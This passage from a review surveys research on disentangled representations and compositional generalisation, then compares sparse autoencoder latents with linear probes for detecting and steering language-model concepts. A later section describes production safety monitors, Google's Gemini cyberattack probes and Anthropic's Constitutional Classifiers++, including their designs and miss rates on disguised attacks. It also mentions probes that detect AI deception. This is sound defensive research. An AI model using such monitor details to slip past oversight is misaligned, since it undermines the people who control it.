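Boosted trees split on one dimension at a time, which helps to explain the strong link. If the cube's position has its own dimensions, a tree trained on red cubes can use only those, and its predictions won't change when the cube is green. But a new colour does change the values the tree uses if position and colour share dimensions. Neural networks can learn to separate mixed factors themselves, and those in this study did clearly better only when the codes were very highly disentangled.

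Disentanglement doesn't help if the encoder gives an unfamiliar picture the wrong code. When Dittadi and colleagues tested encoders on new colours and real photographs, adding random noise to the encoders' training pictures made more difference than disentanglement. With noise, the predictors located the cube in real photographs to within 5% of its range along each axis, on average. The noise had no effect when the encoder had already been trained on those colours.

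The evidence for a benefit is also limited because only the models trained on pairs achieved high disentanglement, so any comparison of more and less disentangled codes is partly a comparison of two training methods.

Moving a robot finger to a cube is a more independent test of disentanglement than predicting the cube's position, which is close to what disentanglement scores already measure. Many of the same researchers ran this test next, in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021). They trained 240 VAEs, half of them on pairs of images, and froze the encoders. They then trained 11,520 control policies with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. Each policy learned either to touch the cube or to push it to a target, and was trained on only four of the eight colours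 used to train its encoder.

When the policies for touching the cube were tested on the other four colours, a few disentanglement scores correlated weakly with success. When the colours were also new to the encoder, there was no correlation. Even the weak correlation disappeared when the researchers controlled for how accurately a neural network could read the factors from each code, much as the puzzle study had done. Because an ordinary policy network has no built-in tendency to use separate dimensions, they also tried adding an L1 penalty to its first layer, which encourages it to rely on few inputs. This generally improved performance on new colours, but more disentangled codes still had no clear advantage.

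A test that needs much less computation did predict which policies would succeed. Träuble and colleagues trained a small network to read the factors from each code and measured its error on pictures with a similar change, such as new colours or real photographs. They used this error to choose 50 policies, which they ran on the real robot without further training. With green and blue cubes, about 80% of these policies brought the finger to within 5 centimetres of the cube. A few labelled pictures from the new setting are therefore more useful to a developer choosing an encoder than a disentanglement score.

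### Why a perfectly separated code can still fail

All these experiments used imperfect encoders, so better disentanglement might still have solved the problem. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, removed that possibility by supplying a perfectly disentangled code themselves. They gave a decoder the exact coordinates x and y and trained it to draw a small blurred spot, which they call a bump, at that point in a grey picture. In one version the coordinates were two numbers, and in others each coordinate had its own group of inputs.

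The training data left out every bump in a square at the centre of the picture. If the square covers positions 10 to 18 in both directions, the decoder was still trained on bumps with x = 14 near the top and bottom edges, and bumps with y = 14 near the left and right edges. Both coordinates of the point (14, 14) are therefore familiar. But when the researchers gave the decoder points like this, it drew several bumps at once. It was blending memorised training pictures, such as those for (14, 9) and (9, 14), which each had one correct coordinate.

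Liang and colleagues describe this behaviour with a measure of how closely the decoder's treatment of two points is related:

similarity = mₓ + m_y − mₓ·m_y

Here mₓ is 1 if the points have the same x and 0 otherwise, and m_y is defined the same way for y. The similarity is 1 when either coordinate matches, so the decoder combined the coordinates with "or". The task requires "and", because the bump belongs where the correct column crosses the correct row.

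The researchers also examined what happened to the coordinates inside the network. At each layer, they calculated how the activations changed in response to a small step in x and a small step in y. They called these two changes orthogonal if they were at right angles, and measured the separation as

factorisation = 1 − |g_xy| / ( |g_xx| + |g_yy| )

where g_xy is the product of the two changes (their dot product), which is zero at right angles, and g_xx and g_yy are their squared lengths. The value is 1 for perfectly separate factors. It fell as the signal passed through the layers, and the strongest distortion was in the region missing from training. Nothing in the training objective rewarded the decoder for keeping x and y apart once it had received them.

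Liang and colleagues found two ways to prevent the failure. One was a decoder that first turned each value of x and each value of y into its own full-sized picture, with a penalty that encouraged these pictures to have a simple structure. The pictures became vertical and horizontal stripes, and the decoder learned to put a bump where two stripes crossed. Without the penalty, the new architecture had the lowest error on familiar points and the highest on new ones, which is typical of memorisation.

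The other solution kept the ordinary decoder and added pictures of single stripes to its training data. A blurred bump is the product of a vertical stripe and a horizontal one, so the stripes show each factor by itself. After training on stripes alone, the decoder drew a plus sign at new points, still combining the stripes with "or". When the training data also included a few bumps from outside the missing region, it learned to draw only the crossing. To reach 90% accuracy, training on bumps alone required a number of pictures proportional to the cube of the picture's width, while training with stripes required a number proportional to the width. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the number of pictures needed by about eight with bumps alone and about two with stripes.

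The experiment clearly shows that a perfect code is not enough to draw new combinations. It is less certain how far the solution extends, because many factors, unlike horizontal position, have no obvious picture of their own. For example, it is hard to say what a picture of "heart-shaped" would look like without a size, position and rotation. Liang and colleagues present their task as a toy problem and do not claim that either method will work everywhere.

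Object-centric models also change how the decoder draws. They divide a picture into a few objects, encode each one, and draw each separately. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) tested whether such a model could reconstruct pill shapes in colours it had seen only on other shapes. Its error was 9.8, compared with 180.3 for an ordinary autoencoder, and an error below 20 is usually invisible on this data set. A related model could draw familiar shapes at new rotations, but a classifier that identified the shapes from its codes fell from 97.7% accuracy to 49.9% on those rotations. The study trained each model only once per test, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, it supports the complaint of Mahon and colleagues that a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the code is usable.

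A network layer designed to work with separate factors may also help. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) represents an object as a set of pairs, such as "colour: red" and "shape: square", and introduces a layer that can look up an object by one property and copy or replace another. The layer had a lower error than standard layers on combinations missing from training, even when two of the factors interacted. The researchers supplied the factors by hand and tested only a single layer, so they have not yet shown that the method works on pictures.

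### The geometry that successful models need

Instead of asking whether a certain kind of code leads to success, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from a model that succeeds and work out what its code must be like. They consider linear classifiers trained on the codes of a fixed encoder, with one classifier per concept, and define success by three requirements:

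- Divisibility: every combination of concepts has some region of the code that the classifiers would label correctly.
- Transferability: classifiers trained on any suitable subset of the combinations label all the others correctly.
- Stability: training on a different suitable subset gives the same probabilities for every picture.

A suitable subset can be very small. For yes/no concepts, it may consist of one starting combination and the combinations that differ from it in one concept, like the blue square, red square and blue circle in the earlier example. Uselis and colleagues proved that a code can meet all three requirements only if it has the form

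z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k

with one vector for the value of each of the k concepts, and only if the steps for different concepts are orthogonal. Changing blue to red must always move the code by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the shape, and that direction must be at right angles to the step from square to circle.

The proof relies on the known fact that linear classifiers, given enough training by gradient descent on the usual loss, settle on the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. When only one training example is red, it must lie exactly at the edge of this gap. Choosing a different training subset can make any other combination the only example of its colour. Stability requires the same boundary for each subset, so every red example must lie at one edge of the gap and every blue example at the other.

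Changing a square to a circle therefore can't move the code towards or away from the colour boundary, so the shape step runs parallel to that boundary. The shortest path across the gap must then join two pictures that differ only in colour. This makes the colour step perpendicular to the boundary and equally long for every shape, so the codes for the four combinations of colour and shape form a rectangle.

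An invented example shows why the right angle between the colour and shape directions matters. A blue square has the code (0, 0) and a red square has (2, 0). If changing a square to a circle adds (0, 1), the blue circle is at (0, 1) and the red circle, which is left out of training, is at (2, 1). A colour classifier trained on the other three puts its boundary where the first number equals 1, so it labels the red circle correctly. If the change to a circle instead adds (−1.5, 1), the blue circle is at (−1.5, 1) and the boundary stays the same, but the red circle is at (0.5, 1), on the blue side. The classifier therefore mislabels it, even though the code is still an exact sum of a colour part and a shape part.

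This geometric condition is less strict than disentanglement, because the steps don't have to line up with the dimensions. The earlier code made of colour + position and colour − position meets it exactly, although its DCI disentanglement is 0. A disentangled code that gives each factor its own dimension, with a fixed step for each value, also meets it, as does any rotation of that code.

The theorem is consistent with the failures described above because it gives a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. Every code that meets the three requirements must have orthogonal steps, but a system with such a code can still fail for another reason. The decoder in the bump experiment had exactly the right input and failed because of how its later layers processed it.

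Uselis and colleagues also prove that, for yes/no concepts and linear classifiers trained in the same way, linear and orthogonal codes are sufficient for handling new combinations. But the codes must have this structure for every combination, including those missing from training. An encoder can arrange all its training pictures neatly and still put a missing combination, such as a red circle, in the wrong place. Montero and colleagues found this kind of failure in 2022. The result also covers only linear classifiers, not networks that have to draw a picture or control a robot.

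Uselis and colleagues then looked for the geometry in existing models. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which learn by matching pictures with captions, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. For each concept value, such as "heart", they averaged the codes of all pictures with that value. They then predicted each picture's code by adding up the averages for its values. The predictions explained a share of the variation between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for random baselines. The steps for different concepts were also fairly close to right angles. Their average cosine similarity, where 0 is a right angle, was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

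They also trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. In three data sets, including dSprites and MPI3D, models whose codes were closer to a sum of separate parts had higher accuracy on the new combinations. This is again a correlation, and a generally better encoder might improve both measures. The combinations were new to the classifiers, but the encoders had already learned from very large collections of pictures. Like the easier tests of Dittadi and colleagues, this one therefore requires only the predictor to generalise. The theory has the same limit because it assumes a fixed encoder.

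They also show that a code needs at least k dimensions for linear classifiers to read k concepts correctly in every possible combination, however many values each concept has. This requirement is easy to meet for pictures with six or seven factors, but a language model that stores more concepts than it has dimensions cannot meet it for all combinations. Whether SAE latents can be combined in new ways is therefore a separate question.

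### Separate networks for separate factors

The largest recent evaluation suggests that ordinary image networks still struggle on strict tests. Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, on six data sets with labels for every factor the models had to predict. They counted an answer as correct only if every factor was right. No model generalised to entirely new values, but nearly all were perfect on familiar combinations. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with c. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models scored close to 100% when c was at least 2 but struggled when it was 1.

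This explains only part of the disagreement among earlier studies, some of which used easy splits and others hard ones. Camposampiero and colleagues got results similar to Schott's on dSprites and Shapes3D, but much better ones on real pictures from MPI3D. They could not identify the reason because the two studies used different models, image processing and task formats. Training for up to 240 times as long did not solve the problem, and networks pretrained on a large photograph collection generally did worse than those trained from scratch.

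The best results came from using a separate network for each factor. One network learns only shape, for example, and another only colour, so the errors in predicting colour never change the shape network. This beat the strongest ordinary architecture by 21 percentage points on average, but it multiplies the size of the model. The researchers therefore designed a cheaper version, the Attribute Invariant Network, in which each factor has its own first layer and final classifier and all factors share the large network between them. The shared part processes each factor separately. Accuracy on new combinations, in per cent, with the same basic network in each case, was:

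| | One ordinary network | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN (puzzle pictures) | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D (cars from various angles) | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR (scenes with simple objects) | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| Extra weights | none | 6.4–16% | 300–600% |

These large gains are the best evidence so far that separation can help with new combinations when the encoder has to generalise too. However, the separation here is a property of how the network learns, not of a code scored for disentanglement. Neither design guarantees that the factors end up independent, and even the separate networks got about half of the new combinations wrong on Cars3D and CLEVR. Both designs also require factors that are known in advance and a label for each one, whereas researchers originally hoped that a model could discover the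 factors from unlabelled pictures.

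## Whether sparse autoencoder features detect concepts better than linear probes

Many practical tests of SAEs are about detection. A developer has texts labelled for some property, such as whether the user wants help with a crime, and needs a classifier that recognises the property in new texts. SAE latents contain no information that the activations lack, so an SAE probe can beat a linear probe only by learning more from the same examples.

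### Why a few latents might be enough

The hypothesis is that a probe on a few latents is less likely to fit accidental patterns when data are scarce, mislabelled or shifted, because it has fewer weights. On Gemma-2-9B, an open model Google released in 2024, a linear probe has 3,584 weights, one for each dimension of a layer, while a probe on 16 latents has 16.

Choosing the 16 latents can also cause overfitting. Suppose an SAE has 131,072 latents, each of which fires on a random half of all texts, and the developer has five positive and five negative examples. A latent unrelated to the task has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so about 128 latents will match by luck. Sparsity makes such matches much rarer. If each latent fires on only one text in a hundred, almost none will fire on all five positive examples by chance. The hypothesis is therefore reasonable even with very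 few labels, provided the SAE has a latent for the concept.

SAE probes also have a disadvantage because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations. In a post about their study of 113 tasks, Kantamneni and Engels explain that they therefore expected SAE probes to do worse than linear probes when data were plentiful. They hoped that when a good linear probe was hard to learn, having a few meaningful inputs would outweigh the lost information.

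### The test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes/no tasks and tried to include difficult ones. Some tasks were to decide whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. Each task had at least 100 test examples, and the average was 1,945. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the activations for its last token at layer 20, where the baselines did best.

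To build an SAE probe, they gave each latent a score:

difference = | average activation on positive examples − average activation on negative examples |

The researchers kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. For example, a latent that averages 4.0 for basketball players and 0.5 for other athletes scores 3.5, so it ranks above a more active latent that averages 9.0 and 8.5 and scores 0.5. The researchers then trained logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the chosen latents. They used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents from Google DeepMind's public collection.

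The five baselines used the raw activations: logistic regression with an L2 penalty, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, a nearest-neighbour method, boosted trees and a small neural network. Each had ten possible settings. The researchers used the "quiver of arrows" comparison to measure what SAE probes added to these baselines when the validation data were reliable. When the data were misleading, they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression.

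| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows | Picked on 14 of 113 tasks; slight average loss |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows | No average gain at any size |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver of arrows | No average gain at any ratio |
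| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Direct | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test texts | Direct | Often worse |

The small loss in standard conditions was unsurprising. The results with few examples count more against SAE probes, because a short list of meaningful inputs should help most there. SAE probes were selected on validation data for up to 40 tasks in the harder conditions, but selecting them did not improve the average test score. With very few examples, several methods often classified the validation data perfectly, and the researchers broke such ties in favour of the SAE probe, so its frequent selection there is weak evidence that it was better.

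Wrong labels affected the validation data too, so the researchers compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe that used 128 latents. The SAE probe did better on several individual tasks but performed poorly as the share of wrong labels grew. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues had found that SAE latents from photographs held up better than ordinary features when many labels were wrong. The two studies used different kinds of model, data and classifier, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

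To create shifted data, Kantamneni and colleagues used harder versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment, translated the texts of three tasks into other languages, and, in three others, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression often generalised better than the SAE probe. One of the translated tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it did not fire on the French phrase. Its description mentioned living rooms and parlours but did not indicate that the latent was much less sensitive to other languages.

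The researchers repeated the standard, scarce, unequal and mislabelled conditions with Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, and again found no overall benefit. They did not repeat the shifted tests.

The comparison could be unfair to SAEs because each SAE probe added to the set is another chance to select a method that does well only on the validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that SAE probes also did worse on average in a direct comparison between the best SAE probe and the best baseline. The researchers also used test results in standard conditions to decide which SAEs and how many latents to use, which slightly favoured SAEs.

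SAEs may be valuable on some tasks even if their average performance doesn't show it. A developer would need to recognise those tasks in advance, and performance on validation data did not make this possible.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a single task that matters more directly for safety, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it. They trained their probes on 4,046 prompts and used 1,014 more for validation. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, in which the harmful requests were disguised in unfamiliar ways and some harmless requests looked suspicious. All the activations came from the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

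A dense linear probe, which uses every dimension of the activations, reached an AUROC of about 0.999 on these out-of-distribution prompts, and no single SAE latent matched it. Learning from ordinary text instead of conversations may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage, so the researchers trained them further on chats. This improved the best single latents considerably, and one came close to the dense probe but didn't match it.

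Probes on 2 to 50 latents did better than single latents. With five or more latents, they were nearly perfect on ordinary test data but transferred less well to the shifted data than the dense probe did. Smith and colleagues had predicted that they would transfer better. The researchers got similar results when they chose latents by L1 regression instead of the difference in averages, so a poor selection rule probably doesn't explain the weaker transfer.

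In another experiment, the SAE's reconstruction error hurt probe performance mainly on the shifted data. The researchers trained one dense probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstruction of them. On ordinary test data, the second probe scored only about 0.002 lower. On the shifted data, it scored 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with an SAE trained further on chats.

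The dense probe scored 0.999, so this test could hardly show an SAE doing better. Wu and Wei (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* that the wording alone reveals the label in many public safety data sets, and that probes score almost perfectly on some of them after only 32 examples. Smith and colleagues made their task harder than that, but a linear probe still solved it almost perfectly. SAEs might compare differently on a task that linear probes do worse on. The linear probe also benefited from the SAEs, because the researchers had used latents to find and remove misleading formatting differences before the comparison.

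Smith and colleagues report that linear probes also did better than SAE probes when Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested both for detecting deceptive behaviour by a language model. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, methods trained with labels outperformed SAEs at detecting concepts.

### Combining evidence from many tokens

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2024) was more favourable to SAEs and found that SAE probes could be slightly better than linear probes at detecting misuse of biology. The advantage depended on combining information from the whole prompt by max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation on any token. If a latent fires on one revealing word in the middle of a long prompt, max-pooling preserves that signal, while a probe that reads only the last token may miss it.

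Kantamneni and colleagues objected to the baseline. Anthropic's researchers had treated the raw activations the same way, taking the highest value of each dimension across the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of pooling worked poorly on raw activations, whose single dimensions usually mean little, and proposed an attention probe instead:

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights aₜ are the softmax of xₜ · q

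Here xₜ is the activation vector for token t. The probe learns a direction q, which determines how much each token counts, and a direction v, which determines how strongly the token indicates the concept. The softmax turns the values of xₜ · q into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has three tokens with values of 0, 0 and 4 along q. Their weights are about 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96. If their values along v are −1, −1 and 3, the attention probe gives a score of about 2.9. A plain average of the values along v would be 0.33, because it weights all three tokens equally.

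The new baseline removed much of the apparent advantage. On a random selection of the 113 tasks, SAE probes that read only the last token beat a baseline without attention probes 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling the latents raised this to 19.6%. When the baselines also included attention probes, and validation data determined whether each method used its pooled or last-token version, SAE probes won 8.7% of the time. On a hate speech detection task, the attention probe reached an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.722 for a linear probe on the last token. Most of the improvement from pooling therefore did not require an SAE.

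Anthropic's result may still be correct for its own task. It came from a single data set, which Kantamneni and colleagues could not access, and that data set may be one of the minority on which SAE probes perform better. Pooling also matters more for some tasks than for others. It gave only a small advantage in DeepMind's experiment on harmful requests, and Smith and colleagues suspect this is because the model had already gathered the relevant information at the token that ends the user's message.

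Gallifant and colleagues also reported in 2025 that SAE probes did better than baselines on safety-related data. They pooled latents over the whole text, used the full dictionary, and reduced each latent to on or off. Their baseline used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the on/off step separately and found that it made SAE probes worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that the positive and negative studies need not contradict each other, since the studies differ in pooling, latent selection, classifier training and baselines. They warn against attributing the whole disagreement to any one of these differences.

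Goodfire and the Japanese technology company Rakuten developed the detector of personal information that Google DeepMind cited as a success for SAEs. The detector did worse than the alternatives on English-only data, so its overall advantage must have come from the rest of the data, presumably text in other languages. By contrast, the latent for "living room" failed in French. A detector built from several latents may still work in another language when a single latent does not. Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that such tools work, and the result would be stronger evidence if a team with no such interest repeated the test against strong attention probes.

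### Newer sparse autoencoders

SAE designs have improved since the 113-task study began, so newer SAEs might change the result. Kantamneni and colleagues checked for this by testing eight designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma-2-2B, a smaller version of Gemma-2-9B. The newer designs did slightly better, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, tested a later SAE design on the same 113 tasks. Their SAE applies a learned linear transformation to the activations, then uses the same set of directions both to detect concepts and to rebuild the transformed activations. It clearly beat earlier SAEs on a different set of 36 tasks, but improved on them only marginally on the 113 tasks, where a Matryoshka SAE, a 2024 design, did better in one setting.

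Noroozi and colleagues' evidence is too limited to support their claim that improved SAEs have answered the objections from the 113-task study. They tested only the standard condition, without scarce labels, wrong labels or shifted data. They also restricted their probes on raw activations to a small number of dimensions, which is a much weaker baseline than a linear probe on all of them.

Experiments on artificial data give a more precise picture of how well current latents detect concepts, because the researchers know exactly when each concept is present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated activations with 768 dimensions that contained 16,384 concepts, each with its own direction. They matched every latent to the closest concept and measured how well it detected that concept using

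F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the detector catches. Latents from the best SAEs had an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the 4,096 most frequent concepts averaged 0.974. The probes had an advantage because only they learned from labels. But a developer who already has labels faces the same choice, and would do better to train a probe than to look for a latent.

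*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests new combinations of familiar concepts, again with artificial data. On combinations missing from training, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than the same kind of classifier trained on raw activations. Sparse codes computed from the true dictionary with a slower search did much better, so the poor result does not apply to every sparse code.

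### What developers use for monitoring

Wu and Wei describe probes on activations as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. The monitored model already computes its activations, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. In January 2026, Google and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of such systems, which read the activations without an SAE. Both teams included people who knew SAEs well. Joshua Engels, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the negative results of 2025, helped develop Google's probes. Hoagy Cunningham, who led one of the first studies of SAEs in language models, led Anthropic's work on probes.

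Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of its Gemini models. The hardest problem was length. Training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. Some of their results, in per cent, were:

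| Detector | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Attacks missed in long prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05 | 99.1 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 87.9 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe with a moving window | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 0.3 | 6.1 | 2.04 |

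The overall error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and most users are harmless. The ordinary attention probe, which had reduced the advantage of pooled latents, missed most attacks in long prompts. Its weights must sum to 1 across the whole prompt, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can outweigh a short request. The moving-window version computes a separate score for every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Anthropic's researchers also took a maximum when they pooled latents in 2024, and Google's results show that this also works on raw activations if the probe first learns what to detect.

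The moving-window probe's error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the probe for most prompts and sending the 8% or so where the probe's result was uncertain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error than either alone, though the uncertainty in all these comparisons is large. When a language model rewrote attacks to hide their purpose, the probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

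Anthropic's system also has two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it writes a reply. The probe is trained to detect harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each training label covers a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly, so the training loss gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. The probe also averages its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it.

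If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on a small language model examines the conversation. The final score combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run a larger classifier on everything. People paid to look for weaknesses made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and a language-model classifier overlapped less than the errors of two language-model classifiers. This helps explain why the probe improved detection as well as reducing the computing power needed.

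The success of these systems doesn't prove that SAE probes would have done worse. The compute needed to run them wouldn't alone rule them out either. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent depends only on its own weights and threshold, so a monitor that needs 16 latents can compute only those 16. But a TopK SAE has to compute all its latents to find the largest. Training would take more resources, because a developer would need a new SAE for each new model before building any detectors from it, while a linear probe needs only labelled examples.

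The number of labels that a linear probe needs seems to fall as models grow. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and 1 million labels, using pairs of examples that differed only in the words that decided the label. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. For judging whether a statement is true, they fitted the results from Qwen2.5, a family of open Chinese models, with

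floor = 0.15 · N^−0.22

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) · 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

N is the number of parameters in billions, D is the number of labels, and the floor is the error that remains however many labels the probe gets. With 1,000 labels, the formula predicts an error of about 0.32 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.18 for one with 72 billion. Its predictions typically differed from the measurements by about 0.03. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the probe on the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, needed 8,200 labels to bring its error halfway down from guessing to the floor, while the probe on the largest needed 240.

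SAE probes are most likely to outperform linear probes when there are too few labels to train a good linear probe. If linear probes for other concepts also need fewer labels as models grow, the range of label counts where SAE probes could do better will shrink, unless SAE probes also need fewer labels in larger models.

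## Whether sparse autoencoder features steer models better than simpler methods

A direction that is good for detecting a concept may be poor for producing it, so detection results don't show whether SAEs are useful for steering. A developer might steer a chatbot to keep to a topic, write in a certain style or stop producing one kind of code. An SAE supplies thousands of ready-made directions to try, each with a description of the texts that activate it.

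Early results were mixed. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda started from a known steering vector for GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, which subtracts the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger". They ran the "Anger" activations through an SAE and steered with only the most active latent. This latent produced more angry text than the full vector while doing the same damage to the model's ordinary predictions. For steering towards weddings, the latents they picked by hand as meaningful did much worse than the original vector, though they improved that vector by removing two directions that only represented spaces.

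### How the methods work

Setting a latent f to the value α, with the SAE's reconstruction error added back, moves the activations x to x + (α − z_f) d_f. The size of the push therefore depends on z_f, how active the latent already was. With α = 10, a token where the latent is at 0 moves 10 units along d_f, and a token where it is at 4 moves 6. A token where it is at 12 moves 2 units backwards, although the aim was to strengthen the concept. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, avoids these reversals by adding the same amount everywhere:

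x′ = x + α d_f

This version doesn't need the encoder. The SAE contributes a single direction, which is easy to compare with directions from other sources.

The simplest alternative is the difference of means, computed from texts with and without the concept. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead changes the model's weights by replacing a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. Training adjusts only B and A, while W stays fixed. If W has 3,584 rows and columns, it holds about 12.8 million weights, but B and A together hold only about 29,000 if B has four columns and A has four rows. Both methods need examples of the concept, while prompting needs only a written instruction.

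### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods and several others on two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Google DeepMind's SAE latents, so every concept came with a latent that should match it. The methods that learn from examples had 144 synthetic texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. Generating these texts cost less than a cent per concept.

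To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. They chose the best strength on five instructions and reported results on the other five. A language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

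The score is 0 if any of the three is 0. Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction is to explain how to boil an egg:

| Invented response | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good recipe, no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Good essay on the bridge, no egg | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Recipe timed by a walk across the bridge, clumsily written | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
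| Weak in every respect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single zero sinks a response that is otherwise perfect. The lowest possible score above 0 is 1, which helps in reading the averages. SAEs averaged 0.165, so between 8% and 17% of their responses avoided a zero. Prompting averaged about 1.07 on the larger model, so more than half of its responses did. These are the averages over all four layers:

| Method | Steering score | Wins against SAE | Detection AUROC |
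|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trains edits to the activations) | 0.741 | 89.0% | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5% | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE latent matched by description | 0.165 | 50% | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |

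Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, trains one direction per concept to detect the concept and make the model produce it at the same time. For detection, even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, far above the sparse autoencoder latents matched to concepts by their descriptions.

The linear probe detects concepts about as well as any method but steers worse than the SAE. For example, suppose a concept moves the activations by (1, 0), while unrelated differences between texts move them back and forth along (1, 1). The best probe direction is (1, −1), because it ignores the unrelated differences. But adding (1, −1) to the activations also lowers the second number, which the concept itself leaves unchanged. The difference of means would recover (1, 0) here. The same difference between detecting a concept and producing it may explain why using labels to choose latents greatly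 improved the SAE's detection but not its steering.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE's low scores are partly due to the descriptions, because automatic labels tend to identify individual words and miss abstract concepts. A latent could steer well towards one concept and still score 0 because its description was of another. For Gemma-2-2B, the SAEs were also trained on the base model rather than the chat version used in the test.

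### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Descriptions usually come from the texts that activate a latent, but steering depends on what happens after the latent is active. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure this effect directly. They multiply the latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token predictions, which gives the 20 tokens the latent should favour. Then they amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find which of those tokens now ranks highest. With r as its rank, p as its probability and V as the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they calculate

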